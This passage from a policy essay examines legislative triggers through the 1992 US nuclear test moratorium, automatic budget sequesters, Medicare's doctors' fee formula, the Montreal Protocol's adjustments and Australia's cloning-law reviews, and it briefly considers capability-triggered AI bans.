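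Reid thought an American example would have little effect on countries that wanted the bomb. He said India and Pakistan would not stop their nuclear work because the United States stopped testing, since they feared each other and China. He was right about both countries, but his argument did not address Mitchell's point about Russia and France.

As with the anti-satellite bans, supporters attached the amendment to a spending bill that the president needed. The bill also paid for the superconducting super collider, a huge physics project in Texas, and Bush was running for reelection. After the House accepted the restrictions by 224 to 151 in September, a senior Republican source told the Los Angeles Times that this made a veto politically impossible (*Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*).

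This time the amendment was permanent law, so supporters would not have to win the vote again every year. Bennett Johnston, the Louisiana Democrat managing the bill, noticed that it would outlast the one-year spending act containing it and thought the Armed Services Committee should study it first. Exon initially seemed to believe that the amendment would last only a year. When Johnston corrected him, Exon replied that no such measure could bind future Congresses.

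### Clinton's promise and China's test

Bill Clinton took office in January 1993 and had to decide what would happen after the nine-month halt. Graham writes that all the other national security agencies wanted to use the 15 permitted tests. He argued for extending the moratorium because the military had no interest in buying the safety devices, which would have cost about $6 billion, and because American tests would probably lead Russia and France to resume theirs. He also doubted that the United States could persuade Ukraine to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory while testing its own in Nevada.

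The argument reached the cabinet in May. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he would accept Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's judgment on whether the weapons needed testing. O'Leary brought two laboratory experts, who said the stockpile would have no safety or reliability problems for at least ten years. She supported the moratorium, while the secretaries of state and defense still wanted the 15 tests.

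On July 3 Clinton announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons until September 1994, as long as no other nation did. This went further than Congress required, since the statute would have let him resume testing once he had met its reporting rules. He also added his own condition about foreign tests, three years before the one in the law could take effect.

By early September, American intelligence agencies were certain that China was about to test. Graham recalls that Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, asked the cabinet members whether the policy should change. Les Aspin, the defense secretary, answered, "Our policy should not be determined by what some people in Beijing do!" and everyone agreed. China tested in October, and the United States did not respond with a test.

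Graham wanted this result and may have embellished his account. But Aspin had argued for the 15 tests in May, so his answer suggests that officials had quickly come to value the moratorium for its own sake. His answer also exposed a weakness in Clinton's promise. A condition that covers every other country lets the least cooperative one decide when the restraint ends, and the cabinet did not want to give China that power.

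### The deadline of 1996

Mitchell had predicted that a fixed end date would make the United States work for a treaty, because otherwise it might have to stop testing alone. In June 1996, during negotiations in Geneva on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Reid and Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, proposed an amendment to keep testing possible after the September cutoff. The White House was "strongly opposed", according to a letter in the Congressional Record (1996), and said the proposal "could not come at a worse time". The Senate did not adopt the amendment.

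The United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty on September 10, 1996, 20 days before the American cutoff. The law probably helped, because it had set that month as the target for a multilateral ban, and the approaching end of American tests made the American offer to stop more believable. But Clinton had already called for a comprehensive ban as a candidate, and countries without nuclear weapons had demanded one for decades, so there might have been a treaty without the law, though perhaps later.

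The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them have never ratified it, and a ninth, Russia, revoked its ratification in November 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty therefore never replaced the American statute with a binding international obligation.

### The trigger fires

The American ban applied "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", at which point the prohibition "is lifted". India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea conducted the first of its six tests in 2006. Unlike the anti-satellite bans, the law did not require a certification, so no president could decide whether India's test counted. India and Pakistan also announced their tests, so there was no doubt that they had taken place.

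The wording is still in force. The US Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2018) records that Congress rewrote the section in January 2013. Congress kept the sentence on underground tests and its exception, and added a ban on spending money to maintain the ability to test in the atmosphere.

A lawyer could argue that Congress revived the ban by re-enacting the sentence. That would be hard to defend, because the exception still covers any foreign test after September 30, 1996, including the tests of 1998. Even if the 2013 amendment had revived the ban, North Korea's test six weeks later would have lifted it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) calls the American moratorium voluntary and notes that several foreign states have tested since 1996, but it mentions no dispute over whether the statute is still binding. Two older treaties still limit American tests,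 by banning them in the atmosphere, in space and under water and by capping underground ones at 150 kilotons.

The ban ended in 1998 because the law allowed American testing to resume after a test by "a foreign state", not only by "Russia". India's decision to test that year cost Russia the statute's protection, although Russia, the rival Exon had in mind, had announced no test since before the law passed. The ban would have survived under the House's wording.

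A narrow clause also has a drawback. If the law had named only former Soviet states, China could have tested openly every year while the United States remained bound. Drafters could instead list the countries whose tests would threaten their own country. They would have to guess which countries to include, and lawmakers would need to revise the list as countries gained or lost strength. Still, a rival could rely more on such a law than on one that any of nearly 200 governments can end by testing.

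### How small a test counts

Congress did not define "nuclear test", and a very small explosion can be hard to classify. In early 1993 several American agencies wanted the future test ban treaty to allow explosions of up to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT). They later proposed exempting only experiments yielding up to four pounds. The United States now reads the treaty as a "zero-yield" ban, which forbids any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction.

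Some experiments remain lawful under that standard. In a subcritical experiment, scientists study weapon materials without starting such a reaction, and the United States had conducted 34 of these by May 2024. Hydronuclear experiments do release a little nuclear energy, but Russia and China may consider some of them permissible, according to a National Academies report cited by the Congressional Research Service.

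Since 2019 the State Department has accused Russia of experiments that exceeded zero yield. In February 2026 the United States also accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the western desert. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which maintains American warheads, said the Chinese test was "decoupled", meaning that the device exploded inside a large chamber. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits close to the surrounding rock, which carries much of the shock wave to distant sensors. A chamber reduces the shock that reaches the rock, so the explosion looks smaller than it was.

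China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and said Washington was inventing excuses to resume testing (Singh, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blasts*, 2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. He adds that the network may be unable to tell a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. The treaty, which is not in force, would allow inspectors to visit the site at short notice.

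Kimball campaigns for the treaty, and American intelligence agencies may have unpublished evidence. But the government has admitted that such tests are difficult to detect. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. Researchers recorded the blast with seismometers, low-frequency sound detectors and electromagnetic sensors, and sampled the chemicals and radioactive tracers it released. They will use the data to check their models of the signals an underground nuclear explosion produces at a distance, but the experiment cannot establish what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

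If no country had tested openly since 1996, the legality of American tests could now depend on this disagreement. Congress did not say who would judge the evidence, so a president who wanted to test could declare that the ban had ended, and opponents would have to ask a court to interpret a faint seismic signal.

Congress could make the trigger clearer by setting a minimum yield, for example by counting only explosions large enough for monitors to identify reliably. A rival could then test below the limit without ending the ban, though it would learn less from a smaller test. Congress could also leave the judgment to a panel of seismologists or require the president to publish the evidence, but publication might reveal how the intelligence agencies gather it.

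### Testing "on an equal basis"

On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In December the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear what change in policy, if any, would follow. The United States had not resumed test explosions when Kimball spoke in October 2026.

Trump's phrase works like a trigger tied to rivals' conduct, but it doesn't specify what conduct would set it off. If he meant matching what the United States accuses Russia and China of doing, an equal response might be a tiny underground experiment. He could also have meant explosions large enough to prove a new weapon design, which neither country is known to have conducted in this century. Foreign governments had no statute they could check to find out which he meant.

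That same month, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that "if tests are conducted by others, we will respond in kind". *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time"), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported in September 2026 that Moscow blamed the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force. The article added that the American administration's approach had put the voluntary moratorium in doubt.

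Each government says it will test if others do, but they disagree about whether others already have, so either could resume testing and claim to be responding. This is more dangerous than in 1992, when Russia, France and the United States were arguing over full-sized explosions that everyone could detect.

### Why the United States did not test

The 1992 law permitted a response to a foreign test but did not require one. If it had, the United States would have had to explode a weapon in Nevada after India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. That explosion would have done nothing about the new arsenals in South Asia, and it might have led Russia and China to resume testing. An optional response may deter rivals less than a guaranteed one, but it let American leaders judge whether a foreign test justified one of their own. They decided in both 1993 and 1998 that it did not.

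The main reason was probably that the United States did not need to test. In 1993 Clinton ordered a program to maintain the weapons through experiments, computer models and inspections. The directors of the weapons laboratories still assess the stockpile every year, and in August 2024 the head of the NNSA said there were "no technical reasons" for an explosive test. The weapons have gone without trouble for longer than the ten years the experts had promised O'Leary.

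The United States also had an advantage to protect, because it had conducted 1,054 tests by its own count, more than half of the world's total, and had better computers for using the results. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued in November 2025 that new American tests would give Russia and China a chance to catch up. On this view, the moratorium benefited the United States even without a law or a treaty, as long as its main rivals did not test on a large scale.

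Other countries' restraint mattered for the same reason, but it was never complete. France broke its moratorium with a final series of tests in 1995 and 1996, and China continued testing until July 1996. The United States did not test during this period. After July 1996, none of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty openly tested, and India and Pakistan stopped after 1998. An open Russian or Chinese test would have put far more pressure on the United States to resume testing than North Korea's tests did.

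Presidents have also faced practical obstacles. The government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a decision, and a National Academies study found that environmental and safety rules account for more of the delay than technical work does. A president can waive those rules by declaring a national emergency, but preparing a test would still take long enough for Congress, foreign governments and the people of Nevada to object.

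Presidents who disagreed about the test ban treaty all found that they had little to gain from testing, which explains the moratorium's survival better than loyalty to the treaty does. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 without ending the moratorium, and Trump's nuclear policy review kept the moratorium in 2018.

The statute had its main effect before 1996. It stopped the tests and gave Clinton a deadline for deciding whether to resume them, when most of his advisers wanted to. Without it, the laboratories might have continued testing for years and had less reason to learn how to manage without explosions. Clinton might have stopped the tests anyway, given his campaign promise. But because of the law, Graham and O'Leary had to persuade the government only to extend a moratorium, which was easier than persuading it to begin one.

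Since 1998, other countries that rely on American restraint in nuclear testing have depended on the president's view of American interests. That view was stable for 27 years, longer than many statutes last, until Trump cast doubt on it with a single announcement. A president can order a test without a vote in Congress, although Congress could refuse to fund it. The 1992 law left presidents free to ignore foreign tests, whereas Congress's triggers for reducing the budget deficit required automatic cuts.

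## Automatic budget cuts

Budget law has the longest record of a legislature using automatic triggers to hold itself to decisions it expects to regret. In 1985, 1997 and 2011, Congress passed laws that would cut spending if the deficit, Medicare's payments to doctors or a round of negotiations missed a target. These laws show how lawmakers respond when a trigger they set is about to hurt people who can ask for relief, though foreign rivals played no part in them.

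### The deficit targets of 1985

The federal deficit reached $212 billion in fiscal year 1985, and President Reagan's next budget satisfied neither chamber of Congress. The Democratic House objected to cutting domestic programs while raising military spending, and the Republican Senate thought the remaining deficit was too large. Congress also had to pass a bill raising the limit on federal borrowing. Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings attached a plan to that bill, and the result became known as the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act.

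The act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991, but left Congress and the President to decide how to meet it. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) describes the procedure. Each August the White House's Office of Management and Budget and the Congressional Budget Office forecast the next year's deficit. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing agency, reviewed their work and reported how much spending had to be cut. In most years, no cuts were required if the forecast deficit exceeded the maximum by $10 billion or less. If the excess was larger, the President had to order a "sequester", a set of cuts that eliminated all of it. Half the savings came from defense and half from other programs, and every program in each half lost the same percentage unless it had special protection.

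Congress had until October to avoid the cuts by finding its own savings. Gramm later testified that the aim was to "have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action". The act exempted Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and several other programs, which weakened the threat because defenders of those programs had less to fear if negotiations failed.

The table gives the targets in billions of dollars beside the actual deficits, which come from the government's historical budget tables.

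| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit | Automatic cuts | What became of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | | 221 | 11.7 | Took full effect |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 | None | |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 | 20.0 | A budget deal replaced them after two months |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 | None | |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 | 16.1 | Congress reduced them to 4.55 |
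| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 | About 83 due | Congress replaced the system first |

The government missed every target. Keith (2004), in *Budget Sequesters*, puts the average overrun at about $60 billion in the three years with sequesters. One reason is that the trigger depended on a forecast. The October update counted new laws but kept August's economic assumptions, so a worsening economy did not add to the cuts. Congress could also pass the test by selling assets or delaying payments, which did not reduce deficits in later years.

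By 1987 the original targets were out of reach, so Congress loosened them and moved the deadline for balancing the budget from 1991 to 1993. In October 1990 the White House forecast a 1991 deficit of $147.3 billion, far above the revised target of $64 billion. Automatic cuts to close that gap would have taken 34.7 percent from the defense programs subject to them and 31.6 percent from the others. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion. The threat of cuts had produced the kind of compromise Gramm wanted, but only after five years of missed targets.

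The 1990 agreement also changed what triggered the cuts. Congress limited the money it could appropriate each year and required new tax and benefit laws, taken together, not to increase the deficit. Cuts now depended on the laws Congress passed, so a recession could no longer set off huge ones. The only sequesters under these rules came in 1991. One followed from a drafting error that Congress later corrected, and the other took $13 from every million dollars in the affected accounts.

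Lawmakers still found ways around the new rules. They labeled some spending as emergency spending, and in December 2002 they passed a law that erased the recorded overruns and so prevented cuts for the next four years. Congress restored a similar rule in 2010, then exempted a 2012 law that made tax cuts permanent and added nearly $4 trillion to deficits.

### Who may order the cuts

The first version of the trigger lasted seven months. Representative Mike Synar and a union whose members had lost scheduled cost-of-living increases challenged it in court. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Comptroller General could not decide the cuts, because Congress can remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution as well as by impeachment, and it may not keep that power over an official who carries out the law. The Court held that the Constitution requires that Congress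 "play no direct role in the execution of the laws".

The act included a fallback in case a court struck down the procedure. A joint committee would put the forecast cuts into a resolution, but they would no longer be automatic because the resolution would have to become law. In 1987 Congress gave the decision to the director of the Office of Management and Budget, who works for the President. The director had to use the Congressional Budget Office's technical methods and explain any differences from its report. Since *INS v. Chadha* also prevented Congress from canceling the order by its own vote, the act set up a fast procedure for passing a law to replace the order.

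Congress could use a similar arrangement in a restraint statute. Its auditors could publish an estimate of whether a rival had tested a weapon. A president could still reach a convenient conclusion, but the official who makes the finding would have to explain any disagreement with the estimate.

### Seventeen postponements of a cut in doctors' fees

Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays doctors a set fee for each of more than 7,000 services. These fees do not limit total spending, because doctors can provide more services. In 1997 Congress therefore adopted the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula that adjusted fees according to a spending target. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* explains that the target grew with fees, the number of patients, the economy's output per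 person and the effects of new laws. If total spending since April 1996 exceeded the target, the formula reduced later fees to recover the difference.

The economy grew quickly at first, and doctors received raises of 5.5 percent in 2000 and 5.0 percent in 2001. In 2002 the formula produced a cut of 4.8 percent, which Congress let take effect, but it never allowed another. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) counts 17 laws that overrode the formula between 2003 and April 2014. Congress repealed the formula in 2015.

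The overrides made each later cut harder to accept. Suppose Medicare paid $100 for a service in 2006. The formula called for a 5.0 percent cut in 2007, to $95, but Congress froze the fee at $100. The same law required the 2008 fee to be calculated as if there had been no freeze. That fee came to about $89.90, which was 5.4 percent below $95 but 10.1 percent below the $100 doctors were getting. Congress then raised the fee to $100.50 for six months, so the cut due in July 2008 grew to 10.6 percent. By January 2010 the scheduled cut was 21.3 percent, and for 2012 it was 27.4 percent.

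Official budget estimates had to assume that the cuts would happen, which made permanent repeal look very expensive compared with a short override. In July 2012 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273.3 billion. By February 2013 the estimate had fallen to $138 billion, mostly because spending on doctors had been lower than expected. The lower estimate probably made repeal easier.

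In 2010 Congress missed its own deadlines three times. Medicare must wait 14 days after receiving an electronic claim before paying it, which twice gave lawmakers time to pass an override before the lower fees affected payments. The third time they were almost four weeks late and made the override retroactive.

The formula also gave individual doctors little reason to save money. It cut everyone's fees by the same percentage, so a doctor who ordered few tests lost as much on each service as one who ordered many. Doctors had much more to gain by asking Congress for relief.

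### The cuts that took effect in 2013

In 2011, as the government again approached its borrowing limit, Congress again tried to force itself to negotiate. The Budget Control Act limited annual appropriations for ten years and told a joint committee to find at least $1.5 trillion in further deficit reduction. If Congress didn't enact at least $1.2 trillion of it, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. The committee failed to produce a plan. Congress postponed the cuts until March 1, 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011*, and made them $24 billion smaller before they took effect.

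The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) describes how the spending limits changed through later deals. The defense limit for 2013 fell from $546 billion to $518 billion, and the limit for other programs fell from $501 billion to $484 billion. Congress raised the limits for later years in deals in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. By 2018 the defense limit was $629 billion, above the $603 billion that Congress had set for that year before any automatic cuts. In return, lawmakers repeatedly extended a separate set of automatic cuts to benefit programs, and by October 2019 they had moved the end date from 2021 to 2029.

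The size of the cuts partly explains why automatic budget cuts fared differently from cuts to doctors' fees. The budget cuts that took full effect in 1986 and 2002 were below 5 percent, and the 2013 cuts lowered the spending limits by about 5 percent for defense and 3 percent for other programs. No cut above 10 percent lasted more than two months. But small cuts could fail too. Congress blocked every cut to doctors' fees from 2003 to 2007, though none exceeded 5 percent.

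Agreement among lawmakers mattered more. Nearly everyone in Congress wanted to spare doctors the cuts, and in 2013 a House committee voted 51 to 0 to replace the formula. Lawmakers mainly disagreed about what should replace it and how to pay for the change. In the dispute over the 2011 act, some members insisted that any relief for defense come with equal relief for other programs, so neither side could get what it wanted alone. Relief from either law normally needed 60 votes in the Senate. That requirement helped keep the 2013 cuts in place for a while but did little to preserve the fee formula, because 60 senators could readily agree to override it.

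### When a law can update itself

Kysar treats the 1985 and 2011 acts as "prompting legislation", which threatens lawmakers with a bad result to make them negotiate. She thinks such threats are bound to fail because nobody can choose the right size in advance. Lawmakers evade or repeal cuts that are too harsh, as in 1985, and accept cuts that are too mild, as in 2011. Her account fits both cases fairly well, although it understates how much the threat of cuts in 1990 contributed to the agreement that followed.

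Kysar has more confidence in self-adjusting laws, which she calls "dynamic legislation", because they preserve a policy that lawmakers have already agreed on. She expects such a law to last, since its opponents would have to pass a new law to change it and a president cannot alter it alone.

Price indexing is her best example. If the income tax is 10 percent on the first $10,000 and 25 percent on the rest, someone earning $20,000 pays $3,500. If prices and wages double, the same person earns $40,000 and pays $8,500, more than twice as much, despite being no richer. Indexing moves the $10,000 line to $20,000, so the tax only doubles, to $7,000. Congress adopted indexing for tax brackets in 1981 and still uses it, though in 2017 it switched to a different measure of inflation.

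Kysar's examples include the doctors' fee formula, which also updated itself using economic figures. She calls self-updating laws "very successful" wherever Congress has used them, and mentions the formula's overrides and repeal only in a footnote. The formula is a serious exception. It had a measurable trigger, and its opponents needed a new law each time they wanted to stop it, yet they succeeded 17 times. Kysar could reply that she assumes a well-designed law will follow what lawmakers want, which this one no longer did. But then her theory predicts little more than that Congress will keep a law whose results it still likes.

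A better explanation for the difference is who gains and who loses. Indexing protects most taxpayers from a tax increase that Congress never voted for, and lawmakers who ended it would be responsible for that increase. The fee formula took money from an organized profession, and the savings were spread across so many taxpayers that few would have noticed them.

Even a trigger that provides benefits can fail if it relies on a forecast. Kysar also describes tax cuts that Oklahoma and the District of Columbia tied to their revenues in 2014. Oklahoma used estimated revenue, so a tax cut took effect while its deficits were growing, and the legislature had to repeal the trigger to stop a second cut. The District of Columbia waited until actual revenue exceeded its budget, and its tax cuts took effect in 2018 as planned.

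### Who pays when a trigger fires

These cases suggest that a trigger lasts when it protects many people from a loss, or when it spreads a modest cost among groups that cannot agree on relief. It is likely to fail when an organized group bears the cost and lawmakers can keep postponing it a few months at a time with little immediate expense.

A trigger that ends a ban after a foreign test would impose no direct cost on the companies and agencies that want to resume work, so they would have little reason to ask Congress to delay it. A trigger that starts a ban once an AI system reaches a stated level of ability would be much more vulnerable to delay. A few companies would bear most of the cost, and they could ask for a short delay, like the one the European Union has granted for some duties in its AI Act. By the next deadline they would probably have more customers and more money invested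 in the system, so enforcing the ban would cost more than at the first deadline.

Drafters could discourage delay by attaching a consequence to it, such as a stricter limit later. Congress did something similar when it offset higher spending limits by extending cuts to benefit programs. But most of those cuts were years away, and a later Congress could still repeal them.

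## Bans with scheduled expert review: ozone-depleting chemicals and human cloning

Congress fixed its deficit targets and its formula for doctors' fees years in advance, then had to undo them when they no longer fit the circumstances. Lawmakers can instead pass a ban without an expiry date and have experts review it on a schedule. Governments did this in the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, as did Australia in two 2002 laws on cloning and embryo research. The treaty's members mostly tightened their limits after expert reviews, but the Australian Parliament lifted part of its ban after its first review.

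### A treaty designed to change

Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 25 miles up, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In the mid-1970s scientists discovered that some manufactured chemicals can destroy this ozone. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. When governments met in Montreal in September 1987, scientists had not yet settled what caused the seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

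The governments therefore began with modest limits. The original text, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required countries to hold their CFC consumption to its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. For halons, used in fire extinguishers, it required only a freeze.

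The treaty had an automatic trigger for taking effect, set out in the UN Environment Programme's page *Article 16*. Its limits bound no one until at least 11 countries or regional organizations, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. A country could therefore ratify early without the risk of limiting its own consumption almost alone, but countries with more than a third of world consumption could have kept the treaty from ever taking effect. It took effect on January 1, 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

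The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from nonmembers within a year, so factories in nonmember countries lost their customers in member countries. The treaty discouraged exports to nonmembers too. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to nonmembers. A member that made 100 tons of CFCs and sold 30 to a nonmember would then count all 100 as its own consumption. A nonmember could avoid the import ban if it reported its figures and the members found that it was obeying the limits. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could join and delay their cuts by ten years.

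Starting in 1990, members had to assess the limits at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They had to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels had a year to report.

Members could then change the limits on any listed chemical through an "adjustment". If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of those voting could decide, provided it represented at least half of the members' total consumption. An adjustment bound every member, even those that voted against it, without ratification by national legislatures. It normally took effect six months after formal notice. In 1990 members agreed to an amendment that replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, according to UNEP's text of the amendment. Adding a new chemical was harder, because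 it required an amendment that bound only the countries that ratified it.

### From a halving to a ban

Members used this power at their second annual meeting, in London in June 1990, when they decided to end CFC consumption in 2000 instead of halving it. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), they acted on the basis of the required assessments, and the change took effect in March 1991. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the end date to 1996. That change took effect in September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

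The table shows how much developed countries could consume under each version, as a percentage of the 1986 level. The American column gives the limit that the Clean Air Act amendments of November 1990 set on each company's production.

| Year | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | US law, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
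| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exceptions remained for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers. Members also tightened limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do much less damage than CFCs and which many companies had adopted as substitutes. The formula for the HCFC cap included a percentage of a country's earlier CFC consumption, and in Vienna in December 1995 members lowered it from 3.1 to 2.8 percent. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows that the remaining procedure was simple. The UN sent governments a notice with the new text, and most of the changes took effect six months later.

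The United Nations (2018) reported that the ozone layer was healing and should recover by around the middle of the century. Much of this recovery is due to the later changes, because the original limits would have let developed countries continue indefinitely at half their 1986 consumption.

### The link to American law

Congress tied American law to the treaty in Title VI of the Clean Air Act, which the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2015) reproduces. Congress set its own schedule but defined the Montreal Protocol as including any "adjustments adopted by Parties thereto", so the treaty that American officials had to follow could change without a vote in Congress.

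Congress also ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up the American schedule in any of three situations:

- Current science suggested that a faster schedule might be necessary to protect health or the environment.
- Substitutes had made a faster schedule practicable.
- The treaty's members had adopted a faster schedule.

Anyone could petition the EPA to act, and it had 180 days to answer. If the American law and the treaty conflicted, the stricter rule applied. When the treaty's members moved the CFC phase-out date to 1996, the EPA had to adopt that date, even though Congress had written 2000 into the statute.

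This trigger could only tighten the American limits. If members had loosened the treaty, those limits would not have changed. The EPA could not remove a chemical from the list of the most harmful chemicals, and Congress capped most exemptions at a small share of a company's earlier production. Foreign governments could therefore count on the United States to keep up with the treaty, but the EPA had little power to correct a limit that proved too strict.

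Farmers inject methyl bromide, a pesticide gas, into soil before planting. The EPA had scheduled U.S. production to end in 2001, four years before the Montreal Protocol's deadline for developed countries. In October 1998 Congress forbade the agency to end production before 2005 and required a schedule no stricter than the treaty's "as in effect on October 21, 1998". By fixing that date, Congress seems to have ensured that any later tightening of the treaty's schedule would not automatically apply to methyl bromide in the United States.

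### Promises a court would not enforce

Methyl bromide also led to the main court case on how far American law follows decisions by the treaty's members. The members had agreed to let countries keep using the gas after 2004 for purposes the members accepted as "critical", because farmers lacked comparable substitutes. The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 metric tons. Members deadlocked in November 2003, then met again in March 2004 and allowed 8,942 tons for 2005, including 7,659 tons of new production. They also agreed that countries should take available stocks into account and do everything feasible to reduce their needs.

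The EPA authorized the full amounts. It refused to disclose the size of the national stockpile, which appeared from the court record to be at least as large as the whole exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to make the agency follow the members' conditions. Its expert estimated that the exemption would lead to more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer.

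The group lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that the conditions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. Members had made only an "agreement to agree" on exemptions in the treaty. Treating their later decisions as law would raise a constitutional problem, because Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. Randolph imagined a fuel-saving treaty with Germany and France. If the countries' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he reasoned, nobody would think American law had changed.

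The other members had not objected to the American rule. After the rule took effect, they met to approve exemptions for 2006 and did not use the treaty's procedure for dealing with violations. According to Wiley Rein (2008), the law firm that represented the pesticide's makers, the same court rejected another challenge in January 2008.

The ruling did not affect adjustments. Congress had expressly included adjustments in its definition of the treaty, and both sides agreed that the conditions were not adjustments. The judges' constitutional concern could extend to adjustments, since the Senate does not vote on them either. But the duty to accelerate offers some protection, because an American agency writes the binding rule under powers Congress gave it. A country relying on American restraint would be safer with a number in an adjustment than with a condition in another kind of decision.

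### Australia's cloning ban and its first review

In April 2002 Australia's prime minister and the leaders of its states and territories agreed to ban human cloning and to limit researchers to embryos left over from fertility treatment. Parliament passed two laws that year, as *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian context* (2008) recounts. The Prohibition of Human Cloning Act banned all human cloning, including cloning only to obtain cells for research. The Research Involving Human Embryos Act let scientists use leftover embryos if they had a license.

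The embryo law barred researchers from destroying or damaging embryos created after April 5, 2002, which removed any incentive for clinics to create extra ones for research. This restriction had its own expiry date, April 5, 2005. The rest of the two laws had no expiry date, but both required an independent review after three years. The government appointed the reviewers in June 2005, so the restriction lapsed before they could say whether it was useful.

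John Lockhart, a retired federal judge, chaired the committee. The other members were three medical scientists, a physician who specialized in ethics, and a lawyer and ethicist, Loane Skene. The committee surveyed the scientific literature, held public hearings around the country and visited research sites. Beran (2005), in *Lockhart review backs therapeutic cloning*, reported that it read more than 1,000 submissions and heard from more than 100 people in six months. In his foreword to the Legislation Review Committee (2005) report, Lockhart asked whether society should criminalize an activity when people's ethical views on it vary so widely. The committee found strong public support for research into incurable diseases.

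The Parliament of Australia's *The Lockhart Review Recommendations* lists the Lockhart committee's 54 unanimous recommendations. The committee wanted to keep the ban on cloning to produce a child but allow some cloning for research. For this research, a scientist would replace the nucleus of an egg with that of a body cell. The egg may then develop into an embryo, whose stem cells can become any type of cell in the body. Researchers would need a license, could not let the embryo develop for more than 14 days, and could never implant it in a woman.

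The committee also wanted the licensing body to be able to approve research that fell outside the law's literal wording but within its "tenor", if it reported each decision to Parliament immediately. This would have been a broad delegated power, meant to keep old wording from blocking new methods that Parliament would probably have accepted.

Prime Minister John Howard's cabinet at first decided to leave the laws unchanged. After members of his party objected, he allowed a free vote, in which members of Parliament did not have to follow their party. Kay Patterson, a former health minister, introduced a bill based on most of the recommendations. The Senate passed it by 34 to 32 in November 2006 and the House by 82 to 62 in December, although Howard and the opposition leader, Kevin Rudd, voted against it. Parliament rejected a proposal to let researchers make cloned embryos with animal eggs.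 The new law took effect in June 2007 and required another review three years later.

### A second review that changed little

Peter Heerey, another retired federal judge, led the second review. By the time his committee reported in 2011, cloning research had produced much less than its supporters had hoped. In 2007, scientists had learned to turn ordinary adult human cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using an egg or an embryo. Opponents of cloning argued that it was no longer needed. Supporters replied that nobody had shown the new cells to be fully equivalent to embryonic stem cells.

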